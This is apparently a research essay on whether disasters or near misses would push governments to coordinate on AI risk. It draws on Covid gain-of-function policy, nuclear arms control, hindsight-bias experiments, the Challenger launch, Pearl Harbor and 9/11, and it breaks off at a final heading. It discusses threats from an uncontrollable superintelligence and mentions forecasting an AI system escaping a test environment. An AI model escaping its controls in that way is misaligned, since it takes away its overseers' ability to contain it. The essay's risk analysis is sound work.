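Five conditions helped governments respond to both Chernobyl and the ozone hole: an international body with the right experts already existed, the cause was clear enough, the harm crossed borders, governments had compatible interests, and somebody had prepared a solution. Three Mile Island, by contrast, caused no harm abroad.

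These five conditions may not hold in general. They come from four famous, hand-picked cases, and with more conditions than cases it is easy to explain almost anything. A fairer test would start with a list of all the alarming events in some period, including those that nobody remembers because nothing came of them.

Covid-19 also fits poorly. It harmed every country, and the WHO already existed to bring governments together, but governments took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement. They adopted it in 2025 without the United States, gave the WHO no power to enforce it and put off the detailed rules on sharing samples of dangerous microbes. The politics were bad and the origin of the virus was in dispute, but anyone can find missing conditions like these after an agreement has disappointed them.

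Preparation before a crisis seems to be the exception. Mengesha and colleagues cite a report from the research institute Chatham House on the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack and Covid-19. In all three, people built the networks they needed to respond while the crisis was under way. People can also apply an existing plan to the wrong problem. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that some American officials wanted to overthrow Iraq's government before September 11, 2001, and used the attacks as an opportunity to do it.

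### The dispute over gain-of-function research

In gain-of-function research, some virologists make viruses more infectious or more lethal to study how dangerous strains might arise. This research has become the favourite example of a warning that governments failed to act on. In early 2021 Nate Soares advised people who worried about global catastrophes to treat pandemic policy as a practice run for AI. He told them that if they couldn't get the world to ban such research after a pandemic that had killed millions, they wouldn't get it to coordinate on AI.

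Soares (2022) wrote in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* that, by October of that year, advocates of restricting gain-of-function research after COVID-19 had managed "approximately nothing". He considered this research an easier target than AI because governments often fund it and only a few scientists are keen to do it, whereas companies have enormous financial reasons to press ahead with AI and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. He argued that anyone who needs governments to behave sensibly after an AI warning shot must explain why good advice would carry so much more weight then than it did in 2021. He had some sympathy for the answer that the advisers would be older and more senior by then, but he doubted this would make enough difference.

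Readers who replied to Soares thought he concluded too much from one case. One cited Y2K, asteroid tracking and the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle nuclear weapons. A reader in Britain had found it surprisingly easy to influence policy during the pandemic, and wished more people had tried. Others blamed a lack of effort or public support. One of them mentioned a $30 billion proposal for pandemic preparation that had dropped out of a US spending bill. A defender of Soares answered that controlling AI would be harder than anything governments had done, so their past successes weren't good enough. On this view, Covid-19 was the best chance anyone would get to test whether outside advocates could make a government do much better than usual.

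Yudkowsky and Soares repeated the complaint in the August 2025 supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. They take no position on whether the virus escaped from a laboratory, but argue that even a remote chance that it did should have been enough to stop the riskiest research. They say the research continued largely unhindered around the world and the subject became more political, though they acknowledge in a footnote that the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it.

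On May 5, 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. It also suspended federal funding for such work at home until the White House had written a stricter policy, and asked officials to propose ways of controlling research that the government doesn't fund. The NIH then halted dozens of projects. The order allowed 120 days to write the new policy, but the deadline passed in September 2025 with no policy, leaving a suspension instead of permanent rules.

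The United States had also acted before Covid-19. In October 2014 it paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Earlier that year, government laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and someone had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. These accidents killed nobody, but they led to a firmer response than the pandemic did in its first years. The pause lasted until December 2017, when case-by-case review replaced it.

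"Approximately nothing" was therefore too strong as a general claim about governments, and by the middle of 2025 it was wrong about the United States. Soares can still fairly say that the order came five years after the pandemic began and binds only one country. His argument about AI depends mainly on whether governments can coordinate, and the order offers little evidence about that either way. The order also doesn't fit the hopeful theory about senior advisers very well, since it came from a president who blamed a Chinese laboratory for the pandemic and whose allies distrusted many of the leading virologists. Kingdon would probably have attributed it to a change in the politics rather than in the problem.

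Covid-19 is also an odd test of how governments respond to a clear warning, because scientists still disagree about where the virus came from, whereas nobody doubted after Chernobyl that a reactor had exploded. If the virus came from an animal market, it was not a warning about gain-of-function research.

### When leaders' own lives are at stake

The AI researcher David Scott Krueger thinks most of these comparisons mislead. In *Warning Shots: A Theory* (2026), he argues that politicians could usually wait for the first disaster without risking their own lives. They may even have preferred to let public anger force them to act. With AI, the first disaster could kill them too. Krueger expects that leaders who understood this would treat AI as seriously as a possible war with a rival power. His best historical comparison is with nuclear weapons, whose destructive potential governments grasped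 before anyone had set one off.

Leaders can act on theory alone. In 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, calculated that a small amount of uranium could make an enormously powerful bomb. The United States then spent about $2 billion on developing such a bomb before the first test. This spending is evidence that governments can take an unprecedented danger seriously.

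But they responded to the danger by building the bomb before Germany could. Restraint came later. Krueger notes that the United States and the Soviet Union both said after the war that they wanted complete nuclear disarmament and disagreed only about the details. That disagreement was enough to defeat the proposals they made in 1946, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They didn't set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow or ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water until 1963, the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis brought them close to war. So nuclear restraint looks more like a case of governments waiting for a near miss.

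Krueger could reply that a nuclear weapon threatens mainly the people it is aimed at, whereas a superintelligence that nobody can control would threaten whoever built it. This difference would remove much of the reason to race, but only if leaders believed it. A president who thinks of AI as a weapon has more reason to get it first the more powerful it seems. The physicists who worried about the atmosphere understood that their bomb might kill them too, and they checked. They also had a calculation that most of their colleagues could accept, which nobody has yet produced for superintelligence.

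## How knowing the outcome changes judgement

When people judge officials for failing to prevent a disaster, they know the outcome, which the officials didn't. According to the second link in the argument, this knowledge makes the disaster look easy to foresee, so people fix the one weakness it exposed and trust themselves to notice the next. Psychologists have spent fifty years testing whether outcomes look more predictable afterwards, but they have done much less research on whether this stops people from learning.

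### The Gurkha experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the first experiments on hindsight bias with Israeli students in the early 1970s. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of his original 1975 paper, describes how he gave them a short passage about a war they were unlikely to know. The passage describes a campaign that the British in India began against the Gurkhas of Nepal in November 1814. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 fighters, but they were brave and the mountains suited their raiding tactics. The British commanders were used to fighting on plains, their troops suffered from heat and cold, and their officers became cautious only after some sharp defeats. The passage stops before the end of the war.

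Fischhoff asked all the students to estimate, based on the passage, how likely each of four outcomes had been: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement and a stalemate without one. One group of 20 read only the passage. Four other groups of 20 read the same passage with an extra sentence saying how the war had ended, and each group got a different ending. The British won, so three of the four endings were false.

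Students who read no ending gave the British a 33.8% chance of victory on average, and those who read that the British had won gave them 57.2%. The false endings had the same effect. Students who read no ending gave the Gurkhas a 21.3% chance, and those who read that the Gurkhas had won gave them 38.4%.

Fischhoff got similar results with a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and the cases of two psychotherapy patients. He made 24 comparisons, and in every one the students who had read an ending rated it as more likely than those who hadn't. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points, and reading that something had happened roughly doubled the odds students gave it. A class of psychology students with at least a year of statistics showed much the same pattern as a class with none. But only 2.1% of the students who read an ending gave it a probability of 100%, so the rest still thought that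 things could have gone differently.

The endings also changed which facts seemed important. On a seven-point scale, students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of the officers having learned caution from their defeats at 5.78 on average. Students who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11, and those given no ending rated it at 4.28.

None of this yet proves that the students made a mistake, because an outcome can be evidence about how likely it was. Suppose someone draws balls from an urn of red and blue balls, putting each one back, and the first four draws give two of each colour. If the fifth ball is blue, it is reasonable to raise one's estimate of the share of blue balls in the urn. If every mixture was equally likely to start with, the estimated chance of drawing blue rises from 50% to 57%. A student who reads that the Gurkhas won may likewise infer that British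 armies of the time were bad at mountain warfare.

Fischhoff's second experiment gets around this problem. He gave 80 new students the stories with endings and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. If they had understood how much the ending had taught them, they could have allowed for it, but their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high on average. In a third experiment, he asked 94 students to guess the answers of other students who hadn't known the ending. Those who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points too high, overestimating how well the other students had foreseen the outcome.

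The table shows the average probability (%) that students gave each outcome of the Gurkha story. The first figure in each cell is from students who read no ending, and the second is from students who read that this outcome had happened.

| Outcome | Experiment 1: judge the chances | Experiment 2: ignore the ending | Experiment 3: guess others' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8 → 57.2 | 29.4 → 29.8 | 26.4 → 39.4 |
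| Gurkha victory | 21.3 → 38.4 | 23.5 → 21.7 | 24.5 → 42.6 |
| Stalemate, no settlement | 32.3 → 48.0 | 34.7 → 31.9 | 29.5 → 26.6 |
| Stalemate with a settlement | 12.3 → 27.0 | 12.4 → 21.2 | 19.5 → 26.2 |

Fischhoff's most famous story is a poor example of his second result. For three of its four endings, students who tried to ignore what they had read about the Gurkhas gave estimates that were about right. Fischhoff could see no reason for this except chance. For the other three stories, estimates were too high in 11 of 12 comparisons.

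The Gurkha study is in the paper that Fischhoff wrote alone, but Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter and his 2007 post *Hindsight bias* both credit it to Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth. A reader of the post looked through the paper by Fischhoff and Beyth and found no mention of the Gurkhas.

### Misremembered forecasts

The joint paper is about what people remember of their own predictions. Fischhoff and Beyth describe the study in an early version, *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974). Before President Richard Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked students to estimate the chances of 15 possible outcomes for each trip, such as a meeting with Mao Zedong or an agreement on a joint space programme. Between two weeks and several months after the trips, they unexpectedly asked the students to give the same estimates again from memory, or to reconstruct them if they had forgotten.

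For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they really had. The share was 67% when they answered about two weeks after their forecasts and 84% when they answered three to six months after. For events they believed had not happened, only 57% tended to remember giving lower probabilities than they really had, which is close to chance.

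The students reported that 10% of the events they had given no chance took place, but almost none of these surprises remained in their memories of what they had predicted. Fischhoff and Beyth described how this might affect someone who gave an event a 30% chance, saw it happen and now remembers saying 50%. This person may decide to be ready next time for anything with a 50% chance. But the next event of the same kind will again look like a 30% chance beforehand, so it will catch them unprepared.

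Misremembering a forecast is one of three effects that psychologists call hindsight bias. People may also come to see an outcome as inevitable given the circumstances, or as foreseeable. The three often increase together. In the experiments in *Hindsight bias in depression*, people with more depressive symptoms rated bad outcomes as both more inevitable and more foreseeable, and remembered having expected worse. But Hartmut Blank and Steffen Nestler studied how people looked back on Leipzig's failed bid to host the Olympics, and found that people could see the failure as both inevitable and unforeseeable.

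This distinction matters for the argument about AI, which depends mainly on foreseeability. Someone who thinks a disaster was obvious beforehand has reason to trust their own foresight, but someone who thinks it was inevitable and that nobody could have known does not.

Fischhoff's *Hindsight* (1974) describes the case of Carl Bowles, a murderer serving a life sentence in Oregon who had failed to return from an overnight pass earlier that year. Bowles had been a model prisoner, but a local newspaper decided that his record, "as we read it now", showed that he could not be trusted. Fischhoff thought this sort of criticism could teach the prison's warden only not to give passes to prisoners who were obviously going to escape. The more useful lesson was that nobody can reliably predict which prisoners will escape, so the state should redesign the programme to allow for that. Yudkowsky made the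 same complaint about box-cutters more than thirty years later.

### Judging a flood after it happens

To decide whether someone was negligent, jurors have to judge how likely the harm looked before it happened, which is the kind of judgement Fischhoff's students found so difficult. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this in a 1995 experiment, which Yudkowsky summarizes in both his chapter and his post. They used a story based on a real lawsuit, in which a city had decided not to hire anyone to watch a drawbridge, although the bridge might block the river and cause a flood. They told participants that the city was negligent if the foreseeable chance of a flood was greater than 10%.

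Of the people who knew only what the city had known, 76% concluded that a flood was too unlikely to need precautions. Of those who also learned that a flood had happened, 57% found the city negligent. Among a third group, who learned of the flood and were told to avoid hindsight bias, 56% found the city negligent, so the instruction made practically no difference.

Some of the gap may come from sympathy. A juror who knows that a flood has ruined someone's property may want the city to pay for it, whatever the odds were. Either way, officials who make a defensible decision can expect blame if it turns out badly. This gives them a reason to take precautions, at least against disasters after which courts would still be operating.

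### How well the finding has held up

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, found a modest effect. Jay Christensen-Szalanski and Cynthia Willham combined 122 studies in 1991 and found an average correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and rating it as more likely. The bias was stronger for events that had happened than for events that hadn't, as with Nixon's trips. Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies in 2004 and found a *d* of 0.39, meaning that the average answers with and without knowledge of the outcome differed by 0.39 standard deviations. The two results are close, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.35.

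If people's answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.39 means that a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome will rate it as more likely than a randomly chosen person who doesn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. In his post, Yudkowsky claims that people who know the answer "vastly overestimate" how predictable it was. That is true of some people and some questions, but it overstates the average effect.

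FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an open-science group's database of replications, lists one success and two failures among recent attempts to repeat the original experiments. The success came from Chen and colleagues, who repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021) and found an average *d* of 0.60. They also repeated a 1977 experiment by Paul Slovic and Fischhoff on how people judge scientific results, with 608 people, and found an average *d* of 0.40, according to FORRT.

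Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the second experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference between people who knew the outcome and people who didn't. When they pooled all their comparisons, *d* was only 0.12, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.37. That interval is oddly lopsided around the estimate and may contain a misprint. The other failed replication in the database, by Pinto (2024), may describe the same data, because its summary of the result is almost word for word the same as Seda and colleagues'.

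Dull material seems unlikely to explain the failure. People may not feel much need to explain an obscure war, but Chen and colleagues repeated the same experiment and got a large effect. The choice of story could matter more. Fischhoff's students showed hardly any bias about the Gurkhas in that experiment, so a replication that relied heavily on that passage might easily find nothing. Translation and differences between the participants could also have played a part.

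Chance is another possible explanation. If 431 people are split evenly among five groups, a comparison between two of the groups will detect an effect of 0.39 only about 72% of the time. But chance can't fully explain the small pooled result. The bias is probably real, because many studies using different methods have found it, but Fischhoff's way of producing it is less reliable than people might assume from its fame.

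### Very surprising outcomes

A black swan is by definition a great surprise, and surprise can weaken hindsight bias or even reverse it. In 1990 David Mazursky and Chezy Ofir reported that, after some very unexpected outcomes, people who knew what had happened judged it to have been less likely than people who didn't know. They felt they could never have expected it. If people respond to unprecedented disasters this way, they will not come away believing that they would see the next one coming, and the second link fails in the cases most important to the argument.

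In Fischhoff's data, however, the less likely an outcome seemed to students who hadn't read the ending, the more its estimated odds rose when other students read that it had happened. Part of this may be chance, because the rise looks larger when the comparison group happens to guess low. And none of the outcomes was a shock by Taleb's standards. Students who hadn't read the ending gave even the least likely outcome, in one of the psychotherapy cases, an average probability of 6.3%.

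In 2003 the psychologist Mark Pezzo proposed an explanation that could account for both results. Surprise makes people look for a reason. If they find a good one, the outcome starts to seem predictable, and if they don't, they go on feeling that nobody could have known. In *Hindsight Bias*, a survey of the research, Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007) call the effect of surprise "quite complex" and conclude that no single theory explains everything called hindsight bias. Part of the confusion may arise because researchers ask different questions. In experiments by Nestler and Boris Egloff in 2009, surprising outcomes seemed more inevitable afterwards but less foreseeable.

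Responsibility also affects how foreseeable people say an outcome was. Melvin Mark and colleagues found in 2003 that people tend to see a bad result as less foreseeable when it is their own. This may help explain why British government departments called Covid-19 a black swan and Hallett disagreed. Each side had a bias towards its own answer, so we can't work out who was right from their biases.

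If Pezzo is right, the second link depends on whether anyone finds a convincing explanation for the disaster. After most large accidents, investigators spend months looking for an explanation and then publish it. A shocked public may at first believe that nobody could have known, then change its mind when the report comes out. If the cause of an AI disaster remained unclear, people might be less sure that they had seen it coming, but they would also have less to learn from.

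### Wikipedia before and after disasters

Most of these experiments involve individuals who answer questions alone. Societies remember disasters through reports, news stories and encyclopedias, which many people check for mistakes. Aileen Oeberst and colleagues (2018) looked for hindsight bias in Wikipedia, which keeps every old version of its articles and tells editors to rely on reputable sources. They compared versions of articles from before and after a wide variety of events. The article about the Fukushima nuclear plant, for example, already existed before the 2011 accident.

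Most of the articles showed no hindsight bias, but later versions of articles about disasters made the event look more likely than earlier versions had. Oeberst and colleagues then gave people biased articles to read. Afterwards, readers who hadn't known about the event showed hindsight bias, and readers who already knew about it showed more than they had before.

This supports the second link better than the Gurkha experiments do, because it concerns real disasters and a source that millions of people use. It also fits Pezzo's account, since an article that sets out the causes of a disaster saves its readers the work of explaining the surprise. But editors can produce such an article without being confused about the past. Before 2011 few readers wanted to know the height of a sea wall at Fukushima, and afterwards a good article had to mention it. Even if every sentence is accurate, the article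 can give a false impression of how things looked beforehand, because it leaves out the other dangers people were worrying about at the time.

### Whether the bias stops people learning

Fischhoff believed that a past without surprises teaches people very little. Someone who thinks they knew the outcome all along sees nothing wrong with their way of predicting, so they have no reason to change it. This is plausible, and the argument about AI depends on it, but Fischhoff and Beyth acknowledged that they had shown only that memories were distorted, and called the effect on later predictions a reasonable speculation. In 2007 Blank and colleagues still found surprisingly little research on the question.

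Some psychologists see hindsight bias as a by-product of learning. Ulrich Hoffrage, Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 2000 that learning a fact updates people's knowledge, which they then use to reconstruct guesses they have forgotten. Because their knowledge has improved, the reconstructed guesses are too close to the truth. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes a 2023 experiment that supports this. People who learned some facts about a subject remembered their earlier guesses as more accurate than they had been, and also got better at estimating things they hadn't yet been asked about.

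These participants were learning ordinary facts of the same kind, so each was a good guide to the next. An engineer who investigates a failed seal may become better at judging other seals in much the same way. The experiment is less reassuring about a new kind of disaster, because the improved knowledge may not apply, yet people would still remember the outcome as something they had known all along. There is good evidence that people misjudge how predictable the past was, but it is not yet clear whether they prepare any worse because of it.

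### What reduces the bias

Warning people about hindsight bias hardly helps. *I knew it all along* recounts that in 1977 Fischhoff told people about the bias and asked them to avoid it, but it persisted. After reviewing the research in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), he concluded that warnings have no discernible effect, but that having people reconstruct how things looked at the time might help.

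One way to reduce hindsight bias is to ask people how things might have turned out differently. In their 1977 experiments, Slovic and Fischhoff asked people to explain how a study could have produced the opposite result, which reduced the bias but didn't remove it. In a 1988 study by Hal Arkes and colleagues, neuropsychologists who had to give a reason for each possible diagnosis were less influenced by hearing which one was correct. Listing alternatives probably helps because knowing the outcome makes it easy to think of the events that led to it and hard to think of any others. Blank and colleagues caution that it usually takes a lot of effort to reduce the bias by much.

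An accident investigation could describe what else might have gone wrong that year and how serious each danger looked at the time. Few investigations have the time or the mandate to do this, and the people who lost something in the accident may not want to read about accidents that didn't happen.

Yudkowsky recommends writing predictions down in advance. People can then check their memories against a dated forecast, but only if they go back and read it. Fischhoff and Beyth also asked students who had made no forecasts before Nixon's trips to reconstruct what they would have predicted, and their answers were about as biased as the memories of students who had made forecasts. Making a forecast evidently did not prevent the bias by itself. Even people who reread their forecasts may still think that a better forecaster would have known the outcome.

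Written forecasts are most useful in large numbers. A single event can't show that a 5% estimate was wrong, but the Nixon forecasts could show that the students were too sure of themselves, because the students later reported that 16% of the events they had rated at 5% had happened. Forecasters can't build a record like this for human extinction, but they can for smaller AI events, such as whether a system will escape from a test environment by a certain date. They can then check how often the events they thought unlikely happened. But they can only score the questions that somebody thought to ask. Students who looked up their Nixon forecasts could have learned that they had underrated some of the 15 outcomes on the list, but not whether they would have underrated an outcome that the list left out.

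## Whether the warnings stood out before past disasters

Yudkowsky argues that the cost of saving the *Challenger* depends on how many other warnings seemed as serious as the O-ring problem. Acting on all of them would have been cheap if there were two or three, but very expensive if there were hundreds. Investigators and historians have published enough of NASA's records to give some idea of the number.

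### What engineers knew about the O-rings

Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two booster rockets in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup for the first. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), known as the Rogers Commission, found that some engineers had worried about this design since a 1977 test showed the joints opening slightly under pressure instead of closing. By the end of 1982, NASA had accepted that the backup ring might not seal if the first one failed.

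Hot gas burned one of the rings on the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, though nobody had expected gas to touch them. That was the only one of the first nine flights to damage the rings between segments, but six of the next 15 did. Engineers had a good explanation for the increase. They had begun testing the joints for leaks with air at higher pressure, which blew holes in the putty that protected the rings. This had nothing to do with the weather.

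In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its joints at 53°F (12°C), colder than on any earlier flight, and gas got past the first rubber ring in two of them. Thiokol then tested how well the rubber sprang back when a gap opened. At 100°F it stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it still had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the testers stopped.

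On a flight that April, a ring at one booster's nozzle never sealed, and gas burned part of the backup ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, placed a formal constraint on further launches and then waived it for six flights in a row. In July, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned a vice-president in writing that the same failure in a joint between booster segments could kill a crew. But in August, managers from Thiokol and NASA presented the full record of damage to NASA headquarters and concluded that it was safe to keep flying while they worked on a solution.

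On January 27, 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F for the launch of the space shuttle Challenger the next morning. Engineers at Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, recommended against launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature in their experience. Witnesses told the Rogers Commission that George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by this advice, though he also refused to launch against it. Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers, couldn't quantify the danger when asked. Someone else pointed out that gas had also leaked past an O-ring seal on a flight at 75°F.

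Thiokol's people then left the call to talk among themselves. A senior manager told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to think like a manager instead of an engineer, and the company withdrew its objection. Lund later explained that Thiokol normally had to convince NASA that its rockets were ready, but that night he felt he had to prove they would fail, and he couldn't.

The commission concluded that the decision to launch was flawed. The officials who made it didn't know about the engineers' objections or the recent history of damage, and the commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known.

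### How unusual the O-ring problem was

During the call, the managers considered the temperatures only of flights with damaged rings. These ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no pattern, but a pattern appears when the flights without damage are included. All four flights at 63°F or below had damaged rings, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley (1989) used data from before the accident to estimate that the risk of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, the temperature of the joints at launch. They estimated that waiting for 60°F would have cut the risk to about 2%. The University of Waterloo has used their article to teach students the danger of judging a trend from part of the data.

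The statisticians whose simple analysis would have made the O-rings stand out already knew which part to study and which condition to compare it with, so their result is a weaker objection to Yudkowsky than it looks. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA to Study 2,000 Safety-Critical Parts* (1986) reported that the *Challenger* had 748 parts that had no backup and could destroy the shuttle if they failed. The rings were damaged on seven of 24 flights, including the four coldest. If temperature made no difference, all four would be among the damaged flights about once in 300 times. Someone who ran the same test on 748 parts with similar records could therefore expect two or three to look this bad by luck.

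Thiokol's engineers, however, had more evidence than a correlation. They had seen in a test that cold rubber failed to spring back, and they knew why that mattered in a joint that opened under pressure. Few of the coincidental correlations found by searching 748 parts would be supported by a test like that.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan thinks the signs looked much weaker to people at NASA. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) describes how she first suspected that managers had broken rules to keep to their schedule, but dropped that suspicion after reading the agency's records. After each flight with damage, engineers analysed it, decided that the risk was acceptable, and used that decision as the standard for the next flight, a process she calls the normalization of deviance. Flights without damage suggested that a repair had worked, unusual damage seemed unlikely to recur, and frequent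 damage became routine. Engineers and managers mostly agreed on these judgements until the night before the launch. Boisjoly himself told the commission that he had been comfortable with flying in normal conditions.

Vaughan points out that over 700 parts had the same safety rating as the boosters' joints, so the word "catastrophe" in Boisjoly's memo was less striking than it seems now. But the rating measured how bad a failure would be, not how likely it was. The wings had the same rating, and they weren't coming back with burns. A better way to judge how much the joints stood out would be to count the critical parts that had come back damaged in ways the designers hadn't foreseen. In *System Effects*, Vaughan reports that many parts behaved unexpectedly on every mission, but that NASA always stopped flying to fix a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct. So its engineers did separate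 clear threats from other problems, but they misclassified the O-rings.

Historians disagree about whether the people responsible for the Challenger launch should have known better. *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, argues in its chapter *The Challenger Accident* that the 1986 investigators judged with hindsight and gave too little weight to a series of test firings in which no joint had leaked. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue instead that people knew about the hazards behind disasters like this one and failed to act for social, political and economic reasons. They want AI developers to learn from this, and they believe that conditions such as constant rush and an unwillingness to hear bad news are widespread in information technology. If so, most companies with these faults must go for years without a disaster,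 so the faults are a poor guide to which companies will have one.

Yudkowsky's claim holds up better for the years before the accident than for the night before it. In 1985 the O-rings were one of several problems that needed money and attention. The boosters' manager told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on the parachutes, because a booster that sank was expensive to replace. On the last night there were far fewer warnings to weigh. Rockwell, the company that built the orbiter, was worried about ice on the launch pad. The Los Angeles Times' *Going Back to Space Is Still a Roll of the Dice* mentions that people had feared ice would get into the main engines, which didn't happen. Hardly anyone remembers the ice now. But NASA could have dealt with both the ice and the O-rings by waiting for a warmer day.

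### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

Roberta Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, gave the best-known account of how a warning gets lost among others. In *Pearl Harbor*, Wohlstetter (1962) asked why the United States was so unprepared for Japan's attack in December 1941 when it was reading secret Japanese codes. She called information that pointed to the attack a signal, and the mass of irrelevant or misleading information around it noise. "After the event, of course, a signal is always clear," she wrote, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study*.

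In September 1941, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report which ships were in each part of Pearl Harbor. American codebreakers had translated the message by early October. It now looks like preparation for a raid, but Tokyo was also asking about ships in Manila, Panama and ports on the American west coast, though in less detail. On November 27 the navy sent its commanders a war warning that named the Philippines, the Malay Peninsula and Borneo as possible targets. The army's commander in Hawaii feared sabotage more than an attack, so he had his aircraft parked close together where guards could watch them, which made them easier to bomb.

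The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in his preface to Wohlstetter's book that planners tend to become obsessed with dangers "that may be familiar rather than likely" (quoted in History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*). This is close to Yudkowsky's point about availability. But Wohlstetter also blamed wishful thinking, rivalry between the army and navy, and a scattered system for passing on intelligence. Better organization could have reduced those problems, so the amount of noise depended partly on how the services handled the intelligence they had.

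### The warnings before September 11

The official commission on the September 11 attacks cited Wohlstetter in its 2004 report. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix suggested that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. In August agents in Minnesota arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, whose behaviour had alarmed his flight instructors. The CIA had known since early 2000 that two of the future hijackers, both suspected members of al-Qaeda, might be travelling to the United States, but nobody put them on a watchlist until late August 2001.

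There was also a great deal of noise. The president's daily intelligence briefings contained more than 40 articles about bin Laden between January 20 and September 10, and most of the threats that summer seemed to concern targets abroad. The commission didn't believe that acting on the Phoenix memo would have uncovered the plot, but it thought the memo might have led the FBI to take Moussaoui more seriously.

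Weak warnings can be much stronger evidence when combined. Suppose that each of two clues is ten times as likely to turn up if there is a plot than if there isn't. If the clues are independent, seeing both multiplies the odds of a plot by 100. If one agent's suspicion prompted the other's, the second clue adds much less. No one in 2001 could combine the flight-school clues this way, because the people who had one mostly didn't have the other. Yudkowsky is right that the agencies had a thousand other warnings to deal with, but the agencies also made it harder for themselves to tell which warnings belonged together.

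### Whether the lessons were narrow

Later changes to airport security support Yudkowsky's complaint that the ban on box-cutters was too narrow a lesson. After a man tried to set off explosives in his shoes in December 2001, screeners began to check passengers' shoes. After British police uncovered a plot in 2006 to blow up aircraft with liquid explosives, passengers could no longer carry large bottles of liquid into the cabin.

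Other reforms went further. In 2002 Congress combined all or part of 22 agencies into a Department of Homeland Security, and in 2004 it created a director of national intelligence and a centre for agencies to share what they knew about terrorism. The commission had called for making imagination a routine part of government, and the new department asked a thriller writer and others to imagine possible attacks. Congress also set aside $5.6 billion for medicines and vaccines against biological and other unconventional weapons, although by then letters containing anthrax had killed five people.

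These measures covered many attacks that had never happened, so the charge is too strong. But they were mainly about terrorism, which accounted for 12 of the 15 scenarios the government chose for national emergency planning. Yudkowsky cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who complained both before and after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 that guarding particular targets took resources away from emergency services that could respond to any disaster.

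Even a broad lesson may not last. After the *Challenger* accident, NASA reviewed every problem on its list of critical parts, made repairs where it could, and set up a new safety office. In 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke up after foam from its fuel tank struck a wing. Engineers had grown used to the foam, much as they had to the burned O-rings. Vaughan found that the safety office never got the independence the Rogers Commission had wanted, and that later budget decisions undid some of the other improvements. Hindsight bias doesn't explain this very well, because NASA understood that the danger went beyond O-rings but kept having to meet a schedule with too little money.

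### What it costs to heed a warning

Acting on a warning is worthwhile on average if the probability that it is true, *p*, is greater than *C*/*L*, where *C* is the cost of acting and *L* is the loss that acting would prevent. For example, if one in 1,000 similar warnings is true and each precaution costs $1 million, acting on all 1,000 costs $1 billion and prevents one disaster. This is worthwhile only if that disaster would have cost more than $1 billion.

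Estimates by Dalal and colleagues imply that waiting for 60°F would have reduced the *Challenger*'s risk by about 11 percentage points. The replacement orbiter cost about $1.7 billion, so a delay was worth up to about $190 million to protect the hardware, without counting the seven people on board. A delay of a few days would have cost far less. But NASA didn't have this estimate, and it had resisted the methods that could have produced one. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes NASA's former head of reliability as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything."

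The rule leaves out some choices. A precaution that prevents only half the loss needs twice the probability to be worthwhile. Someone may also be able to wait and learn more. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* analyses that decision for an intelligence officer who has seen some signs of an attack. Waiting has value if better evidence will arrive in time. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* recommends that military planners who can't count on such evidence make plans that don't depend on a clear warning.

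One precaution can also cover many dangers. If the same measure protects against 50 separate threats, each with a one-in-1,000 chance, it is worth buying if the loss would be more than about 20 times its cost. This is the best argument for the general preparation that Yudkowsky wanted after September 11. The argument is weak when each danger needs its own expensive remedy, such as redesigning the booster joints.

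### When the loss is everyone

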